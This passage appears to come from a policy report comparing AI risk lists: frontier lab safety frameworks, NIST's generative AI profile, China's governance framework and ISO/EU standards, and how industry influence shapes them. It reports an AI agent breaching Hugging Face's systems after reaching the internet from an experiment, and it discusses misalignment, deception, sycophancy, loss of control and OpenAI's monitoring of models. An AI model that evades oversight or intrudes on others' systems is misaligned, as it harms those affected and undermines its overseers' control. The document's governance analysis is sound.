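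OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow a similar pattern. When a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the company requires only security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft. Google DeepMind's misalignment threshold is a "tracked" level, meaning the possible harm is significant but not severe. A model that reaches it gets periodic risk assessments. A model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

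A weaker version of the product explanation fits these differences, because the firmest promises concern risks for which filters and access controls already exist. The state of the research explains the differences at least as well, since engineers know how to build a filter for questions about pathogens but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model has the right goals. Besides oversight and restricted permissions, OpenAI's list of possible safeguards against a misaligned model includes evidence that the model "consistently applies human values in novel settings", which a list written only around remedies that companies can sell would have left out.

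OpenAI also now devotes a lot of computing to the problem. Its new system monitors a model's internal activity while it works and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the model's work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. Customers don't buy this monitoring as a product, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to do it, because it could hardly go on selling models that break into other companies.

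All three companies also allow themselves to do less if their competitors do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Anthropic went furthest in its 2026 rewrite, which separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from a research centre on AI governance, prefers this honesty to promises that nobody would keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

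### Harms that none of the three tracks

None of the three frameworks has an entry for job loss, market concentration, discrimination, electricity use or emotional dependence on chatbots.

Job loss comes closest to qualifying. If AI put a million people out of work and each lost $60,000 a year for four years, the total of $240 billion would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, provided that lost wages count as economic damage. It would probably still fail the fifth criterion, because the losses build up over years and governments can pay benefits or fund retraining. Discrimination may fail a different criterion, because hiring software could already discriminate in 2021. Market concentration has no obvious place in a framework built on tests of models, because it is not something a model can do. The nearest entry is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which mentions "rapid disruptions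 to the global balance of power", but its concern is mainly international security.

Two of the frameworks describe job loss without counting it as a harm. Google DeepMind's highest research threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. One way for Anthropic's models to reach its highest threshold is to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Either event could put many highly paid people out of work, but both companies track the harm that faster AI progress might do to everyone else's safety.

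The companies' stated scope explains these omissions, but the companies chose that scope themselves. OpenAI published its five criteria in the same document that dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind's entry for manipulation shows that a company can include a slow harm in a framework for severe risks if it wants to. The companies may also be protecting themselves, because selling AI successfully could lead to job loss and market concentration even if every model works as intended. But self-protection can't be the whole explanation, because a company that wanted to hide its own part in causing harm would be unlikely to publish a warning that it might lose control of its product.

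### The human-rights criticism

Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, argue that the language of these documents is part of the problem. Developers present risk as an objective property of a model, when people have chosen what to name and measure. Words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" then direct attention to technical repairs and the company's own exposure, and away from people's rights and the question of who must answer for a harm and make amends. Responsibility ends up with the developers and the experts who test their models, and harms that people already suffer can be put off.

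The Hugging Face breach is one example. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". The independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, although it described several human decisions that had contributed to the breach. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had noticed an agent from the experiment reaching the internet in May. Improving the sandbox would not settle who knew about this and who should have acted.

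Domino and Weedon's criticism of how people discussed the breach is strong. They are less convincing when they describe the catastrophes that worry AI developers as imagined and in the future, because the breach was a real intrusion into another company's systems. The frameworks also do not always treat the model as the source of danger. For its highest threshold, Anthropic recommends controls on what a developer's staff, including the chief executive, can do with its AI.

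The developers reply that these documents are meant only for catastrophes. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address others. Google DeepMind likewise describes its framework as a complement to Google's wider responsibility practices. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The narrow scope makes practical sense, since a list that can stop a training run would be hard to enforce if it had fifty entries. The developers' other policies also address harms that the frameworks leave out. OpenAI, for example, tests for emotional reliance as part of its ordinary safety testing rather than under the Preparedness Framework.

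But these policies don't commit the company in the same way. A usage policy restricts what customers may do, and an employer that lawfully replaces its clerks with AI agents is unlikely to break one. Research on societal impacts could measure how many clerks lost their jobs, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model because of the findings.

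## Government risk lists in the United States and China

Governments don't sell filters, audits or insurance, so comparing their lists with vendors' lists can help show whether vendors omit harms because they have no product to sell for them or because the harms are hard to measure.

### NIST's framework and its twelve generative AI risks

In 2020 Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to draft a framework for managing AI risk. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), NIST spent 18 months drafting it, with extensive feedback from government, industry and civil society, before releasing the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

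NIST's framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A bank planning a customer chatbot would put someone in charge of the risks (Govern), work out that the chatbot might give false advice (Map), test how often it does (Measure), and decide what to do about the result (Manage). *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that the framework sets no acceptable level of risk, such as a limit on how often the chatbot may give false advice, and that companies are free to ignore the framework, although some state laws now refer to it.

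The 2023 framework has no full list of risks. It describes what trustworthy AI should be, such as safe, fair and privacy-enhanced, and leaves users to work out what could go wrong. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 later called for a companion document on generative AI. NIST published it in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1), which defines twelve risks. The last column follows a grouping suggested in one of its footnotes.

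| Entry | What it covers | Suggested group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | Confident false answers | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, hate, and advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
| Data Privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or guessing of personal data | All three |
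| Environmental Impacts | Damage to ecosystems from heavy computing | Societal |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance, and outputs that are too much alike | Malfunction |
| Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance, undue distrust, and emotional entanglement | Misuse |
| Information Integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Misuse |
| Information Security | Hacking with AI, and attacks on AI systems | Misuse |
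| Intellectual Property | Copying protected work or exposing trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent | Misuse |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Badly vetted or untraceable outside data and models | Malfunction |

NIST's list includes electricity use and emotional dependence, which OWASP and MLCommons leave out. NIST includes environmental impacts even though it acknowledges that there is no agreed method for estimating them. Oddly, a footnote places the whole Human-AI Configuration entry, which covers emotional entanglement, under "misuse by humans", although a lonely person who grows attached to a chatbot is not necessarily misusing it.

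NIST's list has no entry for job loss. NIST mentions labour markets as an example of where AI's effects go beyond any single system, and notes that few studies had looked at how generative AI in particular affects them.

### Misalignment in the draft and in the final profile

NIST's April 2024 draft mentioned "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under Human-AI Configuration. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, asked for a separate misalignment category, arguing that misalignment can arise without any human interaction and needs its own tests and precautions. MIRI proposed keeping over-reliance, distrust and emotional entanglement in the existing entry and moving deception, power-seeking and unwanted goals to the new one.

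NIST kept the existing entry, without the phrase about misalignment, and did not add the new one. None of the other eleven definitions mentions misalignment either.

NIST says the profile covers risks with an existing base of evidence and does not consider "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That rule was reasonable in 2024, since even MIRI conceded that systems at the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous.

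But NIST did not apply the rule consistently. Its entry on weapons begins with what generative AI may do "in the future", cites research in which language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, and acknowledges that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it describes. MIRI could also cite sycophancy, where a model tells users what they expect to hear, as present-day evidence of misalignment.

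NIST had no filter to sell, even though its emphasis on weapons seems to fit the product explanation, because a filter can block questions about nerve agents. Its mandate did not force the choice either, since Biden's order named evasion of human control alongside weapons and cyberattacks in defining the most dangerous models. NIST's staff most likely emphasized weapons because they found that evidence easier to defend, although another agency could easily have decided differently.

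### What the companies asked for

NIST lists about 80 submissions on the draft profile. Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle sent comments, as did trade associations, universities and safety groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

One of the more detailed submissions came from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies. SIIA (2024) complained that the draft marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", meaning the minimum for every organisation. It also asked NIST to tie each risk to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, and included a table showing how to do this for eleven of the twelve risks.

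The final text has changes that match both requests. Each risk now has a line naming the characteristics it affects, and NIST's introduction to the actions no longer sets a minimum. The list of actions is also shorter. *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts the number of actions in the draft at more than 400, while an unsigned summary, *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, gives over 200 for the final version.

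The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group with very different aims from SIIA's, also wanted the new risks linked to the existing framework, so SIIA does not deserve all the credit. EPIC (2024) recommended treating them as extensions of general AI risks. SIIA thought environmental harm fitted none of the characteristics and should be handled separately, but NIST left it on the list and labelled it "Accountable and Transparent" and "Safe".

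BSA, another trade body, which represents software companies, asked NIST to enable full legal use of data for training, including copyrighted and personal data, and to revise its advice on independent audits (BSA, 2024). The final profile still lists training on copyrighted work as a risk when it is not fair use, and still recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risk.

The closest match in wording is with MIRI, not a company. MIRI recommended protocols to ensure that AI systems are "able to be deactivated when necessary", and the same six words appear in the final profile, in an action about taking systems out of service. NIST credits nobody for the sentence, and the draft may have contained something like it. If the action did come from MIRI, NIST accepted the group's recommendation on deactivation while rejecting its main request.

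Research on public comments gives good reason for caution about any such match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Adjusted for length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups, which counts against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material. In the earlier work that Tran and colleagues review, some studies find that businesses have outsized influence on final rules, while large computational studies find at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the rules contain. In one study of 854 federal rules, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

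All twelve risks in the draft stayed on the list after the companies commented, though a few were renamed and "hateful" replaced "toxicity". The visible changes concern how much a company should do about each risk. Similarly, OWASP's sponsors seem to affect its remedies more than its choice of risks.

### A narrower agenda

NIST's next document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covered only deliberate misuse. It is the second draft of guidance for developers of large general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm. The AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote it. According to the official notice, which frtracker.app reproduces, the institute revised the text in response to comments and added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse.

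Several groups saw their own requests reflected in this draft. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI development, had urged NIST to cover open models and the whole AI ecosystem, and to judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, also asked for a marginal risk approach and for more attention to the whole supply chain. The AI Alliance later announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed changes in line with the group's feedback and praised the new guidance for companies along the supply chain. Because this group had campaigned for stronger AI safety rules and was also pleased with the draft, it is hard to prove that company lobbying produced the changes.

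The comment period ended in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its announcement gave the centre a shorter list of concerns: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems from rival countries, which might contain back doors or spread foreign influence. Misalignment was not among the stated priorities.

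The White House went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In a passage on protecting free speech, it instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The generative AI profile, which the instruction does not mention, has an entry close to each subject: Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts. NIST could comply by deleting a few phrases or by rewriting a quarter of the profile's list.

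NIST does not seem to have revised the framework or the profile by late 2026. *NIST AI 600-1* (Leung, 2026), an April 2026 guide for banks and other financial firms, described the profile as still active and explained all twelve of its risks. The entries the White House objected to are therefore still on a list that companies use, although a compliance officer who knows about the instruction might reasonably put less work into them.

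Officials have shown more interest in adding guidance on AI agents. A web page also called *NIST AI 600-1* says the profile does not cover agents, and describes a February 2026 CAISI initiative as the first sign that such guidance would come. That month, Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026) reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, had asked NIST to say more about agents in a draft cybersecurity profile. This time industry wanted a longer document, on a subject where many companies have products to sell.

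### The White House scheme for reviewing models

On 4 August 2026 the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to hear about a new scheme for checking advanced models. The White House does not plan to publish the scheme, and outsiders know about it only through news reports. *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes several of these reports at length.

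According to Wired, developers can choose to submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. The government then tests the model's hacking abilities on classified benchmarks and shares the model with federal agencies and trusted corporate partners. Axios reported that the scheme leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run.

Hacking is the only risk the reports mention. This may be because there is a large market for protection against it, but national security explains the focus at least as well, as it did in June when officials restricted one of Anthropic's models. A government worried about foreign hackers would test for this risk even without such a market.

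The exclusion of open models is more clearly tied to commercial interests. Masnick quotes a New York Times account in which executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions. The executives built a case that open models are good for American innovation. Several of their companies make such models or sell hardware to businesses that use them, and the reported scheme gives them what they wanted. As with the comments to NIST, this match does not prove that lobbying caused the decision. The link is harder to check here because neither a draft nor a final version is public, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

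Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a hacking test could help developers train for it and might suggest methods to attackers. The government could still publish the names of the risks it checks without publishing the questions. Smaller start-ups and independent researchers don't know which models the scheme covers or what would count as failing, while the largest developers have at least had a briefing.

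### China's framework and its drafters

China's government list, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is public and has an official English translation. A standards committee known as TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, oversees both bodies and guided the project.

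Companies also took part. The acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei along with universities, research laboratories and technical organisations close to the government. Alibaba publishes some of the world's most popular open models, so it had reason to keep open models off the list. Version 2.0 nevertheless contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks, including the worry that they make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The proposed remedy is weak, a single sentence recommending stronger assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others built on it. Company influence may explain the weak remedy, but the government's own support for open models could explain it equally well.

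China's framework sorts nearly 30 risks by source. Some come from the technology itself, such as flaws in a model or its training data. Others come from how people use it, for example to attack a network or spread banned content. Still others follow from widespread use, such as lost jobs. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris compares China's framework with NIST's and two international standards, and similarly separates technical sources of risk from sources in the system's surroundings. He observes that NIST defines risk from the point of view of the organisation using AI, whereas product safety law starts from harm to people and society.

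Version 2.0 is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese regulators to turn it into binding standards and rules much faster than American regulators would. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it.

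### Loss of control, jobs and state security

The framework treats loss of control as a serious risk. Its appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", it suggests circuit breakers and a single control that stops the system. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer on the framework, considers its treatment of extreme risks, including AI becoming uncontrollable, one of the most important updates.

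An off switch is easy to recommend, but it would not help much against a model that hides what it is doing, since operators would have no reason to use it. Still, the Chinese list explicitly includes the risk that NIST dropped from its profile, and the two documents were written only fourteen months apart.

Version 2.0 also covers harms that few vendors list. It warns of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", where the first version referred only vaguely to changing views on employment. It also lists the loss of independent learning and creative ability, and emotional dependence on systems that behave like people.

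Other entries mainly protect the state. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists ideological security among the things that AI-generated content can threaten, alongside national security and citizens' lives and property. When a chatbot accurately answers a question about a banned political subject, the Communist Party considers itself harmed, though the person who asked has suffered no injury. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs secondary, and they think that is unlikely to change. Chinese companies' own policies tend to follow the state's categories.

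Entries that protect ordinary people can also serve the state's interests. Mass unemployment hurts workers, but it also threatens social order, which the framework's first version mentioned in the same sentence as employment. Sheehan and Singer make a similar point about runaway AI, which would escape everyone's control, including the party's. Bureaucratic politics may also play a part. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator uses TC260 and regular updates of the framework to keep its influence over AI policy.

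### Politics and sales compared

The July 2025 instruction to NIST is the clearest case so far of politics acting on a risk list. The presidency changed hands between the profile and the instruction, but the tests for bias still worked, and companies still sold bias audits, carbon accounting and tools for spotting fake content. If commercial interest decided what stays on a list, these subjects should have been fairly safe. The only weakness in this case is that NIST has apparently not yet made the deletions.

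China's entries on political content are also hard to explain by sales. Vendors can sell filters that block banned topics, but companies need these filters because the law requires them to control content, and the censorship rules came long before chatbots.

NIST left job loss and loss of control out of its twelve entries in 2024, while Chinese officials listed both in 2025. Neither sales nor measurement can explain this difference, because Chinese officials have no better way of measuring these harms than American officials do, and no better product to offer against them.

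Party politics does not explain all of the federal government's omissions, however. For *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 684 federal documents against a list of 24 AI risks. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026, a period that includes parts of both Trump presidencies and all of Biden's.

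| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Failures of governance | 267 | 107 |
| Competitive pressure to cut corners | 251 | 41 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

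Almost half the documents mention security, and fewer than 6 per cent mention environmental harm. The collection includes bills that never passed and excludes general laws, such as energy and employment laws, that apply to AI without naming it. The law may therefore offer more protection against some of the rarely mentioned harms than the table suggests.

The federal documents were not written to sell anything, but they neglect social harms much as the vendors' lists do. Hung and colleagues suggest that the parties involved find these harms hard to agree on, and that nobody is clearly responsible for them. This resembles the explanation that an author leaves out a harm because it is somebody else's job. Unlike a sales catalogue, though, the federal documents include a risk that no security company sells a remedy for. More than a third of them mention competitive pressure, which may push developers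 to release unsafe systems.

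## ISO and European standards for AI risk management

NIST and China's TC260 name risks for companies to consider. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many of the best-known AI standards, mainly tell companies how to look for risks and let them identify the risks themselves.

An auditor working from a process standard checks whether the developer looked for risks, recorded them, put someone in charge of them and checked again later. The same process can suit a hospital's scan reader and a bank's chatbot, which no short list of harms could do. But a customer who knows that a company followed the process still doesn't know which harms it considered. A list such as AILuminate sets the harms in advance, so a chatbot that helps plan a kidnapping fails whatever its developer thinks of that harm.

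### What ISO asks of a company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines a company uses to control its AI work. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard organisations can use to certify such a system.

Management has to adopt an AI policy and set objectives. Staff assess the risks to those objectives and decide how to treat them. In a separate impact assessment, they consider how each system could affect individuals and society. The company must state which of the 38 controls in Annex A it applies and justify leaving out the others. It also has to audit itself and correct any problems it finds before an outside auditor decides on the certificate.

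ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives more detailed guidance on identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. It contains advice rather than requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

Both standards have annexes that suggest objectives and risk sources to consider. ISO/IEC 42001 lists eleven objectives: accountability, AI expertise, good training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency. It also lists seven risk sources, including a complex environment, a high level of automation, hardware faults, and immature technology. ISO/IEC 23894 has much the same lists. The risk sources are causes rather than harms, but the guidance on societal impact in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions employment and greenhouse gas emissions. A company must assess its effects on society, but it doesn't have to cover those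 topics or adopt any of the eleven objectives.

ISO's definition of risk gives companies still more discretion. Leone de Castris explains that both standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that this effect can be good or bad.

### One chatbot, two risk registers

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot that some users talk to for hours every evening. The company's objectives are growth, security and privacy, so its risk register lists data leaks, outages and fines. Long conversations help growth, so under ISO's definition of risk the company could record them as an opportunity. Its impact assessment has to consider users, but staff score emotional dependence at 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 2 out of 5 for severity. Multiplying the scores gives 4, which is below the company's own threshold of 10, so the company leaves dependence off the register.

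The second company has made users' wellbeing an objective. Its staff score user dependence at 4 for likelihood and 4 for severity, enter the resulting score of 16 in the register, and add reminders to take a break.

Both companies could get a certificate if they followed their own methods and kept records. A good auditor would ask the first company for the evidence behind its scores and might reject a careless answer. But ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor no threshold to apply instead. Leone de Castris also gives addiction as an example of harm from a system that works properly and makes money. He recommends that companies look at harm to society as well as costs to themselves.

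### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU AI Act leaves standards bodies to work out the details of its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. EU lawmakers have worked this way since 1985, writing only broad "essential requirements". The European Commission explained this in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

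The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show by other means that it complies. General-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice.

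The presumption matters more because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In most cases, then, no outsider checks a company's choice of harms before the product goes on sale.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, largely because ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. One anonymous committee member told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001, and that ISO's definition would have let firms weigh human rights against profit. The dispute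 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The companies lost at least the argument over the definition, which counts against the idea that they control the committee.

### JTC 21 in late 2026

The committee's replacement for ISO/IEC 42001 is EN 18286, which covers how a provider runs its organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

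The standard that deals with harms directly, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, still appears to be a draft. It went out for comment in May. In Germany the comment period lasted from 11 September to 11 November, and the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), cost at least €173.40.

The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. A data centre that lowers a river would therefore count if residents lost safe drinking water, but probably not if it harmed only fish. Lawfully replacing a clerk with an AI system probably does not breach a fundamental right. Emotional dependence could count as harm to health, although most companion chatbots are unlikely to be high-risk systems. The draft does not need a separate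 category for misalignment, because a provider has to consider how its system could hurt people whatever the cause.

For software that ranks job applicants, the provider would start with the intended purpose and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as an employer using the rankings to choose whom to dismiss. It would then trace how a hazard leads to harm. Training data from a mostly male workforce might push women down the ranking, and an employer who trusts the ranking might not interview them. The provider would estimate how likely and how severe this harm is, reduce the risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

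The draft requires objective criteria for that last judgement but sets no acceptable level of risk, so one provider might tolerate a gap between men and women of two interviews per hundred applicants, and another a gap of ten. An annex gives examples of hazards and harms, but it is "informative", meaning that nobody has to follow it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can "tick all the boxes" on bias "and then the harm may still be there".

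JTC 21 is not solely responsible for writing a standard about process, because the Act itself has the same emphasis. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 separate requirements, which four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most called for a process or a document, and one requires only the provider's name and contact details. Most of the team works at Siemens, which sells AI for industry, but their rules for splitting up the text are explicit enough for a critic to repeat the exercise.

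### The delay to the Act

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission had proposed December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The regulation attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to the late standards and to slow preparations by national authorities.

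A private committee helped to delay a public law by missing its deadlines. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling on purpose because they prefer to work through ISO. That is possible, but the investigation contains no direct proof of intent, and inexperience may also explain the delay, since writing standards for fundamental rights was new to everyone involved.

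To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC let an AI standard skip its final vote if the national members approve it at the comment stage, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. Companies could therefore use a first version that omits a harm, even if a consumer group had correctly pointed out the omission.

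### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others named in posts or conference profiles. It found 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

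Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every membership, and its search missed many members. In January 2025 the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were 200 and everyone the search missed came from outside industry, the share for companies and consultancies would fall to 39 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who lists a membership online, but consultants have an obvious reason to list theirs, since a seat on the committee helps them win clients.

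In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but in February 2026 it reported a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of respondents. The membership may have changed in between, but the comparison depends heavily on who the independents are, because self-employed consultants could choose that category. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission didn't give the response rate.

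Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. Two days later, she announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she still wanted more openness. The Commission had already rejected the rules that apply to its own expert groups, arguing that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI.

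### Who can afford to take part

Experts who work on standards usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and the work takes years. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents. A company can fund a full-time specialist, and a consultancy can charge a client for the time and travel, but an academic often has to fit the meetings around teaching.

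Large companies also have an advantage when drafts go to a vote, because national standards bodies cast the votes and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert said of people from seven countries who had voiced very similar opinions, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft staff regularly head at least three national delegations, although the rules require them to present their national committee's position.

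The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. The trade unions' organisation, ETUC, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, from machinery to AI. The Commission says EU money covers most of these groups' costs. One of them, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group that is drafting the risk management standard. The environmental group, ECOS, seems mostly to observe. This may have made it easier to treat environmental damage as a side issue, but the Act's focus on people is a more direct explanation.

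There is a good case for involving industry in writing the standards. A lawyer can write that a hiring tool must not discriminate, but someone has to know how many CVs a test needs and what the software logs. The Commission also points out that companies are the main users of the standards, so a standard that engineers can't apply would protect nobody. Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* agree that the standard-setting system works well for minimum health and safety and for making products compatible, but for digital laws they would put the Commission in charge of drafting. Engineers could then explain what a test can measure without also deciding how much discrimination is acceptable.

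### What a certificate sells

A certificate reassures customers, and a harmonised standard adds some legal certainty. EVS, Estonia's standards body, promotes EN 18286 as a clearer route to showing conformity with the Act. Standards bodies earn money by selling the documents, consultancies by helping companies prepare, and certifiers by carrying out audits. Corporate Europe Observatory counted two people from DEKRA, a testing and certification company, and several each from Deloitte and Ernst & Young.

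None of these businesses depends on selling a remedy for a particular harm. An auditor can charge the same fee whether a client's register lists data leaks or loneliness, so the product explanation does not predict that either would be missing. Sellers do have a reason to prefer process requirements to fixed limits, because a process needs training, paperwork and repeat visits. Companies that buy certificates also have a reason, because they could fail to meet a fixed limit. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that many stakeholders prefer "best practice rather than enforceable requirements".

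ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company that buys the certificate choose most of the harms to consider. The European draft leaves less choice because it specifies whose interests count, but the provider still decides how much harm is acceptable. A job applicant rejected by hiring software has no part in that decision and can rarely see the risk file that records it.

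## How company risk lists enter law in the European Union and California

A harmonised standard gains legal force when the European Commission publishes a reference to it. Lists that companies write for their own use can also gain legal force, often with much less notice.

### Five routes from a private list to a legal duty

The simplest route is citation, in which a law refers to someone else's document or practice. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, does this loosely. It requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" but does not list those practices.

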